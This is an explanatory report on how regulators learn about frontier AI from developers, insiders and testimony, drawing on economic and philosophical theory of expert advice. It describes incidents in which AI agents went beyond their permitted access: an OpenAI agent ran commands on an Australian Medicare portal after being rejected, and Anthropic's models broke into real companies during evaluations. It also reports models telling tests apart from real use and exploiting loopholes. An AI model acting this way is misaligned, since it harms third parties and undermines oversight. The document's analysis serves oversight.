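# How expert testimony and information gaps shape government regulation of powerful AI

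## What developers know that governments do not

Government regulation of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on information held by private companies. Legislators and officials in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere want to know what the most capable AI systems can do, how often they misbehave and whether their safeguards work. Few governments can find this out for themselves, so most rely on what the companies publish or file, on outside testers, and on testimony, meaning statements given as evidence to a public body, under oath or not. This information affects when they act and what kind of rules they write.

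The systems in question run on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. To train a model, a developer runs a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using an enormous amount of text and other data. Developers also use their models as agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on a computer, such as searching websites or running code, to complete a task.

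By the time a model is released to the public, the developer's staff have tested it and often put it to work. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before a public release or without one. On release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests of the model and the model's known risks. The card for Claude Mythos 5, mentioned in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), included two standard tests of how well a model finds previously unknown security holes. The developer chooses which tests go into the card. A model used only internally may have no card, and the legal duties to report on such use have gaps.

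### Nobody knows, or only the company knows

Governments face scientific uncertainty about AI systems, which covers facts that nobody knows, including the developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, gives an example. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. The companies could not resolve the question even with the model weights, test results and specialists, so a parliament could not have resolved it by demanding their documents.

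Testing has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. Meanwhile, capabilities are advancing faster than evidence about their risks, so policymakers must choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the public is exposed to those risks.

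Information asymmetry, where the developer knows relevant facts that the government does not, is a different problem from scientific uncertainty. More research reduces uncertainty, but a test result already in a company's files reaches the government only if the company discloses it, voluntarily or under compulsion, or if someone who saw it talks.

When a developer says it cannot quantify a risk, officials may be unable to tell whether nobody has run the experiment or the company ran it and disliked the result. An insider, meaning a current or former employee who has directly observed a developer's models or practices, may be able to say which is true. This is a reason to hear from insiders even on questions they cannot answer.

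### Seven sources of asymmetry

People who take AI companies to court face the same asymmetry. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and identifies seven things to which the company typically has far better access than its opponent: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. It also describes a Catch-22 in which the opponent needs facts to justify a request for evidence, but the company holds those facts and need not release them until the request is justified. The paper's term for this is the "privatization of proof". Courts declined to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence for criminal trials, in 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over it.

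Unlike a plaintiff, a legislature can pass a law that entitles a regulator to inspect information held by companies. Until it does, its members are in roughly the same position as a plaintiff. Opponents of a disclosure bill will ask for evidence of harm, and the companies that the bill would cover hold much of that evidence.

Anyone can put questions to a released model, but the developer keeps the weights and the unreleased versions, and most outsiders lack the resources to train a copy. Outsiders also cannot infer what an unreleased model can do from the scale of its initial training because, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply afterwards. A company may also run a model internally without the safeguards it places on the public version, so a researcher with an ordinary subscription is testing a different version. Only people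 who have worked with the unrestricted version can report first-hand what it does.

Training data is expensive to gather, and developers treat it as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues note that Meta, in a copyright suit by authors, said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. Even when a developer grants access, searching the data can be laborious. After the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company gave the newspaper's lawyers two virtual machines on which to search the training data for Times articles. After more than 150 hours of work, the lawyers lost all the programs and search results on one of the machines. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the lawyers' handling of the machine. Regulators need to know what the training data contains because an outsider cannot otherwise tell whether a high test score reflects ability or answers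 that were in the data. The engineers who assembled the data can say what they included and left out.

Documentation means the records of design decisions and of what the organisation knew, including internal test results. It is the hardest item to reconstruct from outside, so companies guard it most closely. Published descriptions are a poor replacement. Cen and colleagues describe FST, another DNA program built on the same method as TrueAllele. An audit of its source code, which became available only through a court order, revealed a decision to leave certain weakly informative parts of the DNA out of the calculation. Nobody could have seen this in the published methodology, and the choice later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A system card has a similar limitation. Readers can repeat some of its tests on the released model, but they cannot repeat tests that the card omits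 or learn what staff said about the results.

Internal staff warnings can be the most important information that developers have and governments lack. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The reporters saw the messages, but the claim that no extra security measures followed rests on the word of the employees, who spoke without the company's permission. Any regulator would ask whether the company knew of the weakness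 beforehand. The emails bear directly on that question, and no experiment on a model could have revealed them.

Logs record how people use a system and what it does in practice. Outsiders can simulate users but cannot recreate what real users did. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that in the same New York Times lawsuit, the newspaper first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then resisted handing over even those, citing user privacy and arguing that 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case. A federal judge ordered it to produce them in anonymised form, and OpenAI appealed. Logs are also sometimes deleted, as in a Canadian immigration case described by Cen and colleagues, where the claimant wanted spreadsheets that the authorities had been deleting every day.

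Incidents, the cases in which a system does harm or breaks its limits, are not listed separately among the seven sources. People find them by reading logs, and a developer's logs include transcripts of its own tests as well as records of customers' use. The staff who read those transcripts are usually the first to know that something went wrong.

A government can hire expertise, unlike the other items, but AI companies already employ much of it and the rest is expensive. Cen and colleagues point out that a party also needs expertise to make a precise request. An official who does not know that a developer keeps a transcript of every test run will not ask for the transcripts. A former employee can be more useful here than a cleverer outsider, because the former employee knows which records exist and what the company calls them.

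The last two items, computing power and infrastructure, limit what a government could do even if it had everything else. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to expose its faults, takes a great deal of computing, and developers have built internal tools for it that outsiders lack. OpenAI's search of its own records in the autumn of 2026 also required large resources. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* put the volume at 50 petabytes and the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, and OpenAI used AI to sift the material. A ministry that received the same records could do little with them without similar computing power. Witnesses help least with this shortage, because they can describe what the company's tools are able to detect and whether anyone switched them on, but they cannot supply the computing power or infrastructure.

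Having more of one of the seven items can partly make up for lacking another. Cen and colleagues argue that fuller documentation, together with enough computing power and infrastructure to run systematic tests, can compensate for some of the missing access to a model. By extension, testimony from a direct observer can also fill gaps. It works best when documentation or expertise is missing. It is a poor substitute for logs, because people remember striking cases rather than how often ordinary ones occurred.

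### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 showed the risk of this asymmetry. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal rejected some of its requests. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password, read internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. In the transcript *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent had reached public and non-public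 files but was not believed to have reached personal information.

The chronology is unusually complete because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of the correspondence in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian Eastern time and follow Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents. Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States when it happened.

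| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
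| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Either side could have shortened the initial 54 days. OpenAI could have monitored its agent while it ran, but it found the breach in a retrospective review, which it began after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Services Australia could have noticed an intruder on its own server but did not, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

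Only OpenAI could have shortened the next 29 days. Its security team may have known about the breach for longer, because the documents show only that the team had recorded it by 12 August. In early September, about three weeks after that date, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together on their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI had still not disclosed the breach, which affected an Australian government system.

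OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He did not press the defence that OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, though a company has some reason to check a finding before it alarms a foreign government.

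The Australian government was responsible for most of the remaining two weeks of delay. The email lay unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before it had any effect in the prime minister's office. OpenAI contributed to the delay by writing to a mailbox for public tip-offs and describing the matter as a "security vulnerability" that its review had identified. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* described the tone as almost jaunty. An official checking that mailbox each day had little reason to think this message should go to the prime minister.

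Even after the email, the government depended on OpenAI for much of its information. On 24 September Marles said that the agent had approached three other government websites and behaved as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). One of the three belonged to Victoria's health department. OpenAI gave a fuller and less reassuring account, which TechRadar summarises. Its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and had retrieved configuration details and survey statistics. Another model had used specially crafted queries on a fire-history service in New South Wales to work out information that the service was not meant to reveal. Australia's signals intelligence agency was helping with a forensic investigation by then, but a server's records show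 only what reached the server, not what task the agent had, which safeguards it lacked or where else it had been.

### Records that nobody has read

Developers do not always know what their own models have done. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which outside investigators later examined. On 23 July Anthropic started to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Its staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) describes an evaluation run as a single test session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment and the developer logs its actions for review.

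By the next day they had found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a common form of security training in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment. In four runs, a model broke into the systems of a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's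 application, then stopped once it had evidence that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on the day it occurred. That is longer than OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the faulty set-up. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

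Suppose a committee had summoned Anthropic's executives in June and asked them under oath whether their models had ever broken into anyone's systems. The executives could have sincerely said that they knew of no such case, and an insider willing to speak out could have added nothing. But the answer was in the company's own transcripts and took about a day to find once somebody looked, so this was not scientific uncertainty in the usual sense. A regulator that asks a developer only what it knows will miss facts like this. It also has to ask which records the company keeps, which of them anyone has searched, and what they searched for.

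Once Anthropic knew, it moved faster than OpenAI had in the Australian case. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations three days after the discovery, although it had still not reached one of the organisations when it published its report three days later. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, which had far fewer records to search. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, and its search covered only cybersecurity tests. When it published them, it was still discussing a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to all the transcripts.

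On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. It had been running its own cybersecurity tests on the model and had deliberately given it internet access, so British officials did not need the developer to tell them about the incident.

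## When a regulator should believe an interested expert

Most of the people who could fill these gaps for officials have a stake in what the officials decide. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from such people. Much depends on whether the decision-maker can check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most of the earlier theory on this basis into models where experts can withhold information but not falsify it and models where they can say anything. Philosophers have studied the related problem of how a non-specialist can reasonably choose between specialists who disagree.

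### Advice that nobody can check

The classic treatment of unverifiable advice is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because messages are free to send and the receiver cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

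Suppose a regulator must decide how permissive to be towards a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no restrictions). The best setting for the public depends on how dangerous the model is. The developer knows the best setting, while the regulator knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's choice and the best setting, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The developer's loss works the same way, except that the developer's ideal setting is always 0.1 higher than the public's. The regulator knows the size of this bias.

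The developer's reports cannot stay exactly honest here. If the regulator took every number at face value, a developer that knew the best setting was 0.4 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would start adding 0.2, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer report can survive. Let the developer say either "be strict" or "be lenient", and call the point at which it switches *x*. A regulator that hears "be strict" knows that the best setting lies somewhere between 0 and *x*, so it chooses the middle of that range, *x*/2. If it hears "be lenient", it chooses (1 + *x*)/2. The developer has no reason to lie if, exactly at the switching point, it likes both choices equally. Its own ideal there is *x* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

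*x* + 0.1 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 0.25

This gives *x* = 0.3, and the regulator chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the best setting is 0.2 prefers 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "be strict".

When the truth is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *w*, choosing the middle gives an average squared error of *w*²/12. Without advice, the range is the whole scale, which has length 1, so the regulator's expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. The two messages reduce that loss to 0.031. A third message would not be credible. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that in this case each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three ranges would need a scale at least 1.2 long.

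| Developer's bias | Credible messages | Where the ranges divide | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | No division | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 the dividing point reaches zero, and the regulator gains nothing by asking. These figures also assume that both sides settle on the most informative way of communicating. There is always another stable outcome, in which officials ignore everything the developer says and the developer therefore has no reason to choose its words carefully.

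The developer's bias hurts the developer too. With a bias of 0.1, its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the regulator could believe exact reports. A developer whose interests are fairly close to the public's therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check its claims.

"Be strict" is also the more precise message. It narrows the truth to a range 0.3 wide, while "be lenient" leaves a range of 0.7. The regulator's typical error is about 0.09 after "be strict" and 0.20 after "be lenient". Advice against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than advice in line with it, and officials learn more from a developer's warning about its own model than from its reassurance.

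That lesson holds only if officials know which way the expert is biased. A large developer's call for strict rules might serve its own interest if smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) adds another qualification by considering an expert who has to choose what to learn and pay for it, whereas Crawford and Sobel's expert already knows the truth. Advice that matches the expert's bias can then be more precise than advice that goes against it. A developer might pay for a thorough study of the cases in which its model looks safe and look only briefly at the others.

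If a developer wants the loosest possible rule whatever the truth, regulators cannot rely on what it says about a single scale, such as how risky a model is. They may still learn something by asking it to compare two things. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Its advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, a developer that wants approval for either of two models could credibly say which is safer. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, though. If the developer earned slightly more from one model, it might call that one safer even if it weren't.

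If the regulator let the developer choose, every choice would be 0.1 too permissive, but the loss would be 0.01, less than a third of the loss when the regulator takes advice and decides for itself. Defenders of self-regulation could use this result, but it depends heavily on the bias being small. At a bias of 0.3, the loss from letting the developer decide is 0.09, which is worse than the regulator deciding with no information. Nobody has measured a real AI company's bias on such a scale, and the company's own answer would not settle the question.

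A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, however, and a company that misleads a regulator risks its reputation. Kartik shows that experts can reveal more when lying hurts them than they do in Crawford and Sobel's model, where lying carries no penalty. These risks deter lying only if someone might later discover the lie, so an oath adds more credibility to a statement about a dated email than to an opinion about the next decade.

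### Evidence that can be checked

A developer can withhold documents, logs and test results but cannot easily fake them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, whoever holds such evidence can be expected to disclose all of it voluntarily.

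Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1 that officials can verify, and wants to look as safe as possible. If officials assumed that silent developers averaged 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish its score. Officials would then infer that the remaining silent developers scored between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until every developer except the worst had a reason to publish. On this reasoning, officials hardly need a legal power to demand the scores, because they can simply assume that any silent developer has the worst possible score.

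The argument works only if officials know that the score exists. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), examined what happens when they do not. Some companies are silent because they have no evidence to disclose, so officials cannot assume that every silent company is hiding a bad result. This allows a company that does have a bad result to stay silent without revealing it.

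On the same 0 to 1 scale, suppose officials think there is a three in four chance that a developer has run a certain test. The developer will publish any score above one third and hide any score below it. Officials who hear nothing will estimate the score at one third, which is the average across developers that never ran the test and developers that are hiding a poor result. If the chance that the test exists is only one in two, developers can hide scores below 0.41. If it is 99 in 100, they can hide only scores below 0.09.

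AI developers fit Dye's case better than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Before Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026, it would have reported no break-ins whether it was honest or secretive. An insider can resolve this uncertainty by credibly saying that a company ran a test, even without knowing the result. Officials then know that the company is choosing to stay silent, and the earlier argument for treating silence as bad news applies again.

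If officials treat silence harshly, a developer that expects them to demand every result it has may decide not to run the most worrying tests. The theory therefore supports making sure the tests take place as well as asking for their results.

### Opposed experts and costly signals

Officials can also consult more than one expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's setting to two perfectly informed experts who speak in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two lean in opposite directions, but never helps if they lean in the same direction. When opposing experts can also rebut each other in a longer debate, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth. Each expert has a reason to expose the other's exaggeration, so a claim that both accept is unlikely to be invented.

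For AI, this suggests that a second developer asking for light regulation adds little to what the first has said. A critic who wants stricter rules would add more, but Krishna and Morgan's result depends on both experts knowing the facts. An academic or campaigner who has seen only the public version of a model can question the developer's reasoning, but usually cannot say that a particular test went badly. Former employees are among the few people who may both know the facts and want something different from the company, so a debate between a developer and a well-informed former employee is closer to the theory than one between a developer and an academic.

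Wolitzky describes a cruder way of using two experts. The decision-maker asks both for the truth and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike, so neither gains by lying when the other tells the truth. This assumes that some single action is bad for both experts whatever the truth is, which Wolitzky warns is not necessarily realistic. Such an action would be especially hard to find in AI regulation, because one that hurts a developer, such as delaying its model, may be what its critic wants.

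Some experts make themselves more credible by giving something up. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how employers can learn about applicants from their education. A sacrifice is informative only if it is harder, or less rewarding, for people who lack the quality in question. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over several years, so employees who leave early forfeit their unvested shares. An employee who believes the work could contribute to a catastrophe may be willing to give up that money in protest, while one who thinks the company is behaving well has little reason to.

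Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing even his vested shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to lose equity worth about US$1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares, so he lost much less than he had expected. His refusal was no weaker as a signal, because its strength depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

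Before giving weight to such a resignation, officials would need to know whether a rival compensated the employee for the lost shares and whether the company was about to dismiss them. The resignation is also weaker evidence of sincerity if the employee is already rich, or can expect a book contract or a prominent job as a critic. Even a very expensive resignation shows only that the person is sincere. People have given up fortunes for beliefs that were wrong, so officials still need a way to judge whether the expert is likely to be right.

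### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two specialists contradict each other and doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, the judgement of people who assess experts, each speaker's interests, and each speaker's past record.

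Novices find arguments hard to use because the important premises are usually what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. Novices can check the other premises, which he calls exoteric, and can also watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some sign that the first knows more, even to a listener who cannot judge the points. Goldman is wary of fluency, because a well-coached witness may sound better informed than someone with more expertise. This caution matters with AI companies, which can afford to prepare their executives thoroughly.

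Much of what insiders report is easier to judge than an argument about future risk. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses and can ask whether each was present and could see what happened. An insider who reports that a manager shortened a test is an eyewitness, and a committee can find out whether that person worked on the test, attended the meeting or received the email. If the same insider predicts that AI will escape human control, that is a specialist's opinion, and those checks don't help much. Officials should assess the two kinds of statement separately, even in the same testimony.

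Goldman's treatment of agreement between experts is more mathematical. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, so a listener who began at 50 per cent should move to 67 per cent. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view independently doubles the odds again and takes the listener to 80 per cent. A second expert who merely repeats the first adds nothing, and the listener should stay at 67. In general, if *X* and *Y* both believe a claim *H*, then *Y*'s agreement adds support only when

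P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is false).

A follower who copies *X* only some of the time also fails this test if they are as likely to copy when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. A small group of independent experts may therefore outweigh a larger group that follows one leader.

People who work on AI safety often know each other, read the same essays and move between the same few companies, so their views may not be independent. A hundred signatures on an open letter are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent assessments, and so are a hundred employees repeating their company's position. Two people who found the same fault in different companies' logs would provide far stronger evidence than either group. Officials can partly judge a witness's independence by asking when they formed their view and what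 evidence they had at the time.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and says that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement seems to add something in at least one situation. If an engineer has worked beside a colleague for years and adopts her view after seeing her proved right many times, the engineer's agreement gives the listener some evidence about the colleague's judgement. The listener would still have to know that the engineer followed her for that reason rather than out of loyalty.

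Degrees, professional licences and appointments reflect other people's assessments of an expert. Goldman points out that such credentials are another form of agreement among experts, because established specialists award them to newcomers who have mastered methods and beliefs the specialists already accept. Credentials therefore raise the same problem of independence. They are also limited evidence in frontier AI. A doctorate in machine learning shows technical competence, but no long-established profession certifies people to judge whether a frontier model is safe. A senior job at a developer shows that the company valued the person, which may have little to do with their judgement of risk.

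On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, since companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, or researchers may have read doubtful results generously. Either way, a favourable report from a company is weaker evidence than the same report from a non-profit organisation, and the rare unfavourable one is striking for the reason Crawford and Sobel's theory gives.

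AI developers' shares and salaries give them an obvious interest, but critics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders have great difficulty detecting this. A group that receives grants to reduce catastrophic risk has some incentive to think the risk is large. It usually has less money at stake than a developer, but a regulator should still ask every witness about income, shareholdings and future employment. Disclosure does not remove the problem, because experts who expect officials to discount their advice may exaggerate it further.

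Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only a specialist can assess today, even without understanding the method behind it. He uses the example of a solar eclipse, which ordinary people cannot calculate a century ahead but can see on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right probably knows something that others do not, especially when there were too many possible answers for luck to be a likely explanation.

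*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical of this approach. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a specialist dispute themselves, but argues that assessing the specialists will not reliably lead them to a better justified judgement either. That is a serious objection for a voter with little time. But a regulator can hire staff, question witnesses again and wait to see whether some of their predictions come true, so it may be able to check part of the dispute directly rather than guess which expert is more trustworthy.

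### What the forecasting record shows

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough for outsiders to check. The best-known forecast by a former insider is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, step by step, how AI systems might take over AI research and become vastly more capable than people within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, compared its first part with what had happened. Progress on the measures they could quantify had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

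This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, although it predicted faster progress than occurred. The authors graded the forecast themselves, and they covered only the first year, which was the easiest part to predict. The dramatic claims are about later years. The scenario also describes only one of many possible paths, and some of the authors already expected slower progress when they published it.

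Broader groups of specialists have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on other subjects. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, suggested that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

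A regulator would have prepared too early if it had relied only on *AI 2027*, and probably too late if it had relied only on the median expert. These records do not show that insiders generally forecast better than outsiders. They do give officials reason to doubt anyone who dismisses fast progress simply because most experts expect it to be slow, and to be wary of planning around the most alarming timetable.

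Predictions about a particular company can be more useful to a regulator than predictions about the whole field. For example, the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring identified a specific weakness months before the models broke out. But nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings executives received or how many turned out to be wrong, so outsiders cannot judge from this case how reliable internal warnings usually are. A regulator that could read all the warnings, including the mistaken ones, could work out how often they were right.

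### Two objections to insiders

Critics of insider testimony can point out that people who resign in protest are a self-selected group. Employees who think the company is careful mostly stay and keep quiet, so officials hear disproportionately from those who are alarmed. In a company of 5,000 people, a few would probably consider the work reckless however well the managers ran it, so five resignations might result more from the company's size than from its conduct.

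This selection effect is a good reason not to treat former employees' views as representative of staff opinion, but a weaker reason to ignore what they report. If a former engineer says that a safety test lasted two days instead of two weeks, the company's records can settle the matter, whatever the engineer's temperament. Former employees may even know more than those who stayed, because people who saw the worst problems have the strongest reason to leave.

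The employees who stay are self-selected too. They include people who trust the company, people who need the salary and people whose shares have not yet vested. Their silence is ambiguous, like a developer's silence in Dye's theory, because officials cannot tell whether an employee has nothing to report or is afraid to speak. A confidential survey of current staff, with questions about events as well as opinions, would help correct for both kinds of selection. Officials could also compare the rate of protest resignations across companies and over time, which would be more informative than the raw number at one company.

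Another objection is that insiders' expertise may be too narrow. Someone who has trained a frontier model may know little about labour markets, biological weapons or the effects of legislation. Goldman's definition of expertise supports this objection because it limits expertise to a particular domain, in which the expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. An accurate forecast of benchmark scores is evidence that the forecaster understands benchmarks, but only weak evidence that they understand unemployment.

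The objection is correct, but regulators still need insiders, because specialists on the social effects need to know what the systems can do. An economist who assumes that AI agents can work alone for ten minutes will reach different conclusions from one who assumes a week, and the developer's staff are best placed to say which assumption is closer to the truth. A regulator can therefore divide a question among experts. On biological weapons, an engineer can report how often a model without safeguards gives correct laboratory instructions, a biologist can judge whether a novice could follow them, and a security official can estimate how many people would try. If the engineer offers an opinion on how many would try, officials should give it roughly the same weight as any other well-read person's view.

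## Testimony before legislatures

Legislative committees often invite AI experts to public hearings to make statements and answer questions, and they publish the answers. On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee of the US Senate held a hearing on the attack on Hugging Face, and on 5 October the New York City Council held one on the risks of AI. Former employees of AI companies testified at both, and what the lawmakers could learn depended heavily on who came to testify.

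### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, the chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the subject of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses. The minority can usually invite a witness too, but it cannot call the hearing. In August 2026, 19 House Democrats who wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule a hearing, Common Dreams reported.

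Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the Senate hearing. The witness list in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) includes Chris Painter, president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Both organisations test AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo also testified. Hawley said that he had invited Sam Altman and that Altman had declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Nobody on the panel could speak for the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

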